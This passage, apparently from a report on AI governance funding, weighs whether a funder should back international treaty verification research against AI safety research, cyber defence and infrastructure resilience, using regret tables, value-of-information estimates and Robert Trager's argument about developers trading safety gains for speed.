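| Winner-take-all | 240 | 97 | 0 |

The full programme has the highest average value, at $36 million, compared with about $27 million for the general parts. But a funder who mainly wants to avoid a bad mistake would choose the general parts, because their largest regret is 97, compared with 240 for the full programme. "Hedging" can mean either maximising average value or avoiding the worst mistake, so two funders who agree on all these numbers could still make different choices.

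Waiting may not show the funder which race this is before the political opening begins. The type of race depends on what leaders believe about AI's dangers, and the clearest evidence of those beliefs may be an offer to negotiate, which would come only once the opening had begun. On these figures, knowing the type for certain would be worth $48 million, because the funder could then avoid paying for research that did harm. A delay might therefore be worthwhile if it brought that knowledge before the opening.

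A funder doesn't have to commit $100 million at once, and a field with 15 full-time engineers couldn't use that much well. The funder could spend the first few million on small tests and on training people, then pay for expensive joint facilities if the tests went well or governments showed interest. Starting small gives up part of the head start, which is reasonable if it leads to working designs that a rival might accept, but not if it leads only to years of studies that build nothing.

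The general parts can also do harm, since location reports and power readings can expose a rival's most important data centres. If most of the harm came from these parts, the middle column would lose its advantage.

### Could the money do more good elsewhere?

Even a worthwhile programme may not be the best use of the money. The same grant could pay for research on keeping AI under control, for better cyber defences, or for hospitals and power grids that can withstand an attack. Some of these would help even if no government ever wanted a treaty.

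CFG rates basic AI safety research as very urgent, politically easy and not difficult to carry out. It rates verification one step lower on urgency and political ease, and as highly difficult. These scores favour safety research, but they don't measure what an extra million pounds would achieve. Verification has so few engineers that one new team would be a large addition, though funding it could still be a poor investment if the results are never used.

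In *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (2025), Robert Trager, a co-author of the Oxford report on verification, gives a reason not to rely on safety research alone. He describes developers who must trade safety against performance, for example when deciding how long to test a system before release. A new safety technique lets them have more of both, but competition may push them to take most of the gain as performance unless each can check that the others are holding back too.

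Suppose a new technique would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 10 per cent at today's pace, but competing developers use it to move faster until the risk is back up to 18 per cent. The technique has then reduced the risk by two percentage points instead of ten. A verified agreement on pace would preserve the full ten-point reduction.

The argument is plausible, but Trager's short talk doesn't measure how much safety developers would give up. The argument also supports verification only to the extent that an agreement is likely. If verification research had a 1 per cent chance of producing the agreement in this example, its expected gain would be 0.08 points, far below the two points from the safety technique. To match the technique for the same money, the research would need a 25 per cent chance. If it cost a tenth as much, a 2.5 per cent chance would give the same return per pound.

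If competition were so intense that developers used the whole gain to go faster, the safety technique alone would achieve nothing, and any chance of a verified agreement would be worth more. But an agreement would also be harder to reach in such a race. Trager's reply is therefore a better argument for funding some of both than for moving money from safety research to verification.

This objection applies less to spending on defence and resilience. A backup power supply keeps a hospital running whether or not AI developers have slowed down. However, companies might take more risks if they believed society could cope with the results.

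Some of these projects would also compete for the same people. An engineer who can protect a network tap from a state could protect model weights instead, and a treaty would need good weight protection early too. The least is lost when one piece of work serves both verification and weight security, such as a tamper-proof enclosure or a monitored exit from a data centre, and the most when someone spends three years on a joint facility that neither government has asked for.
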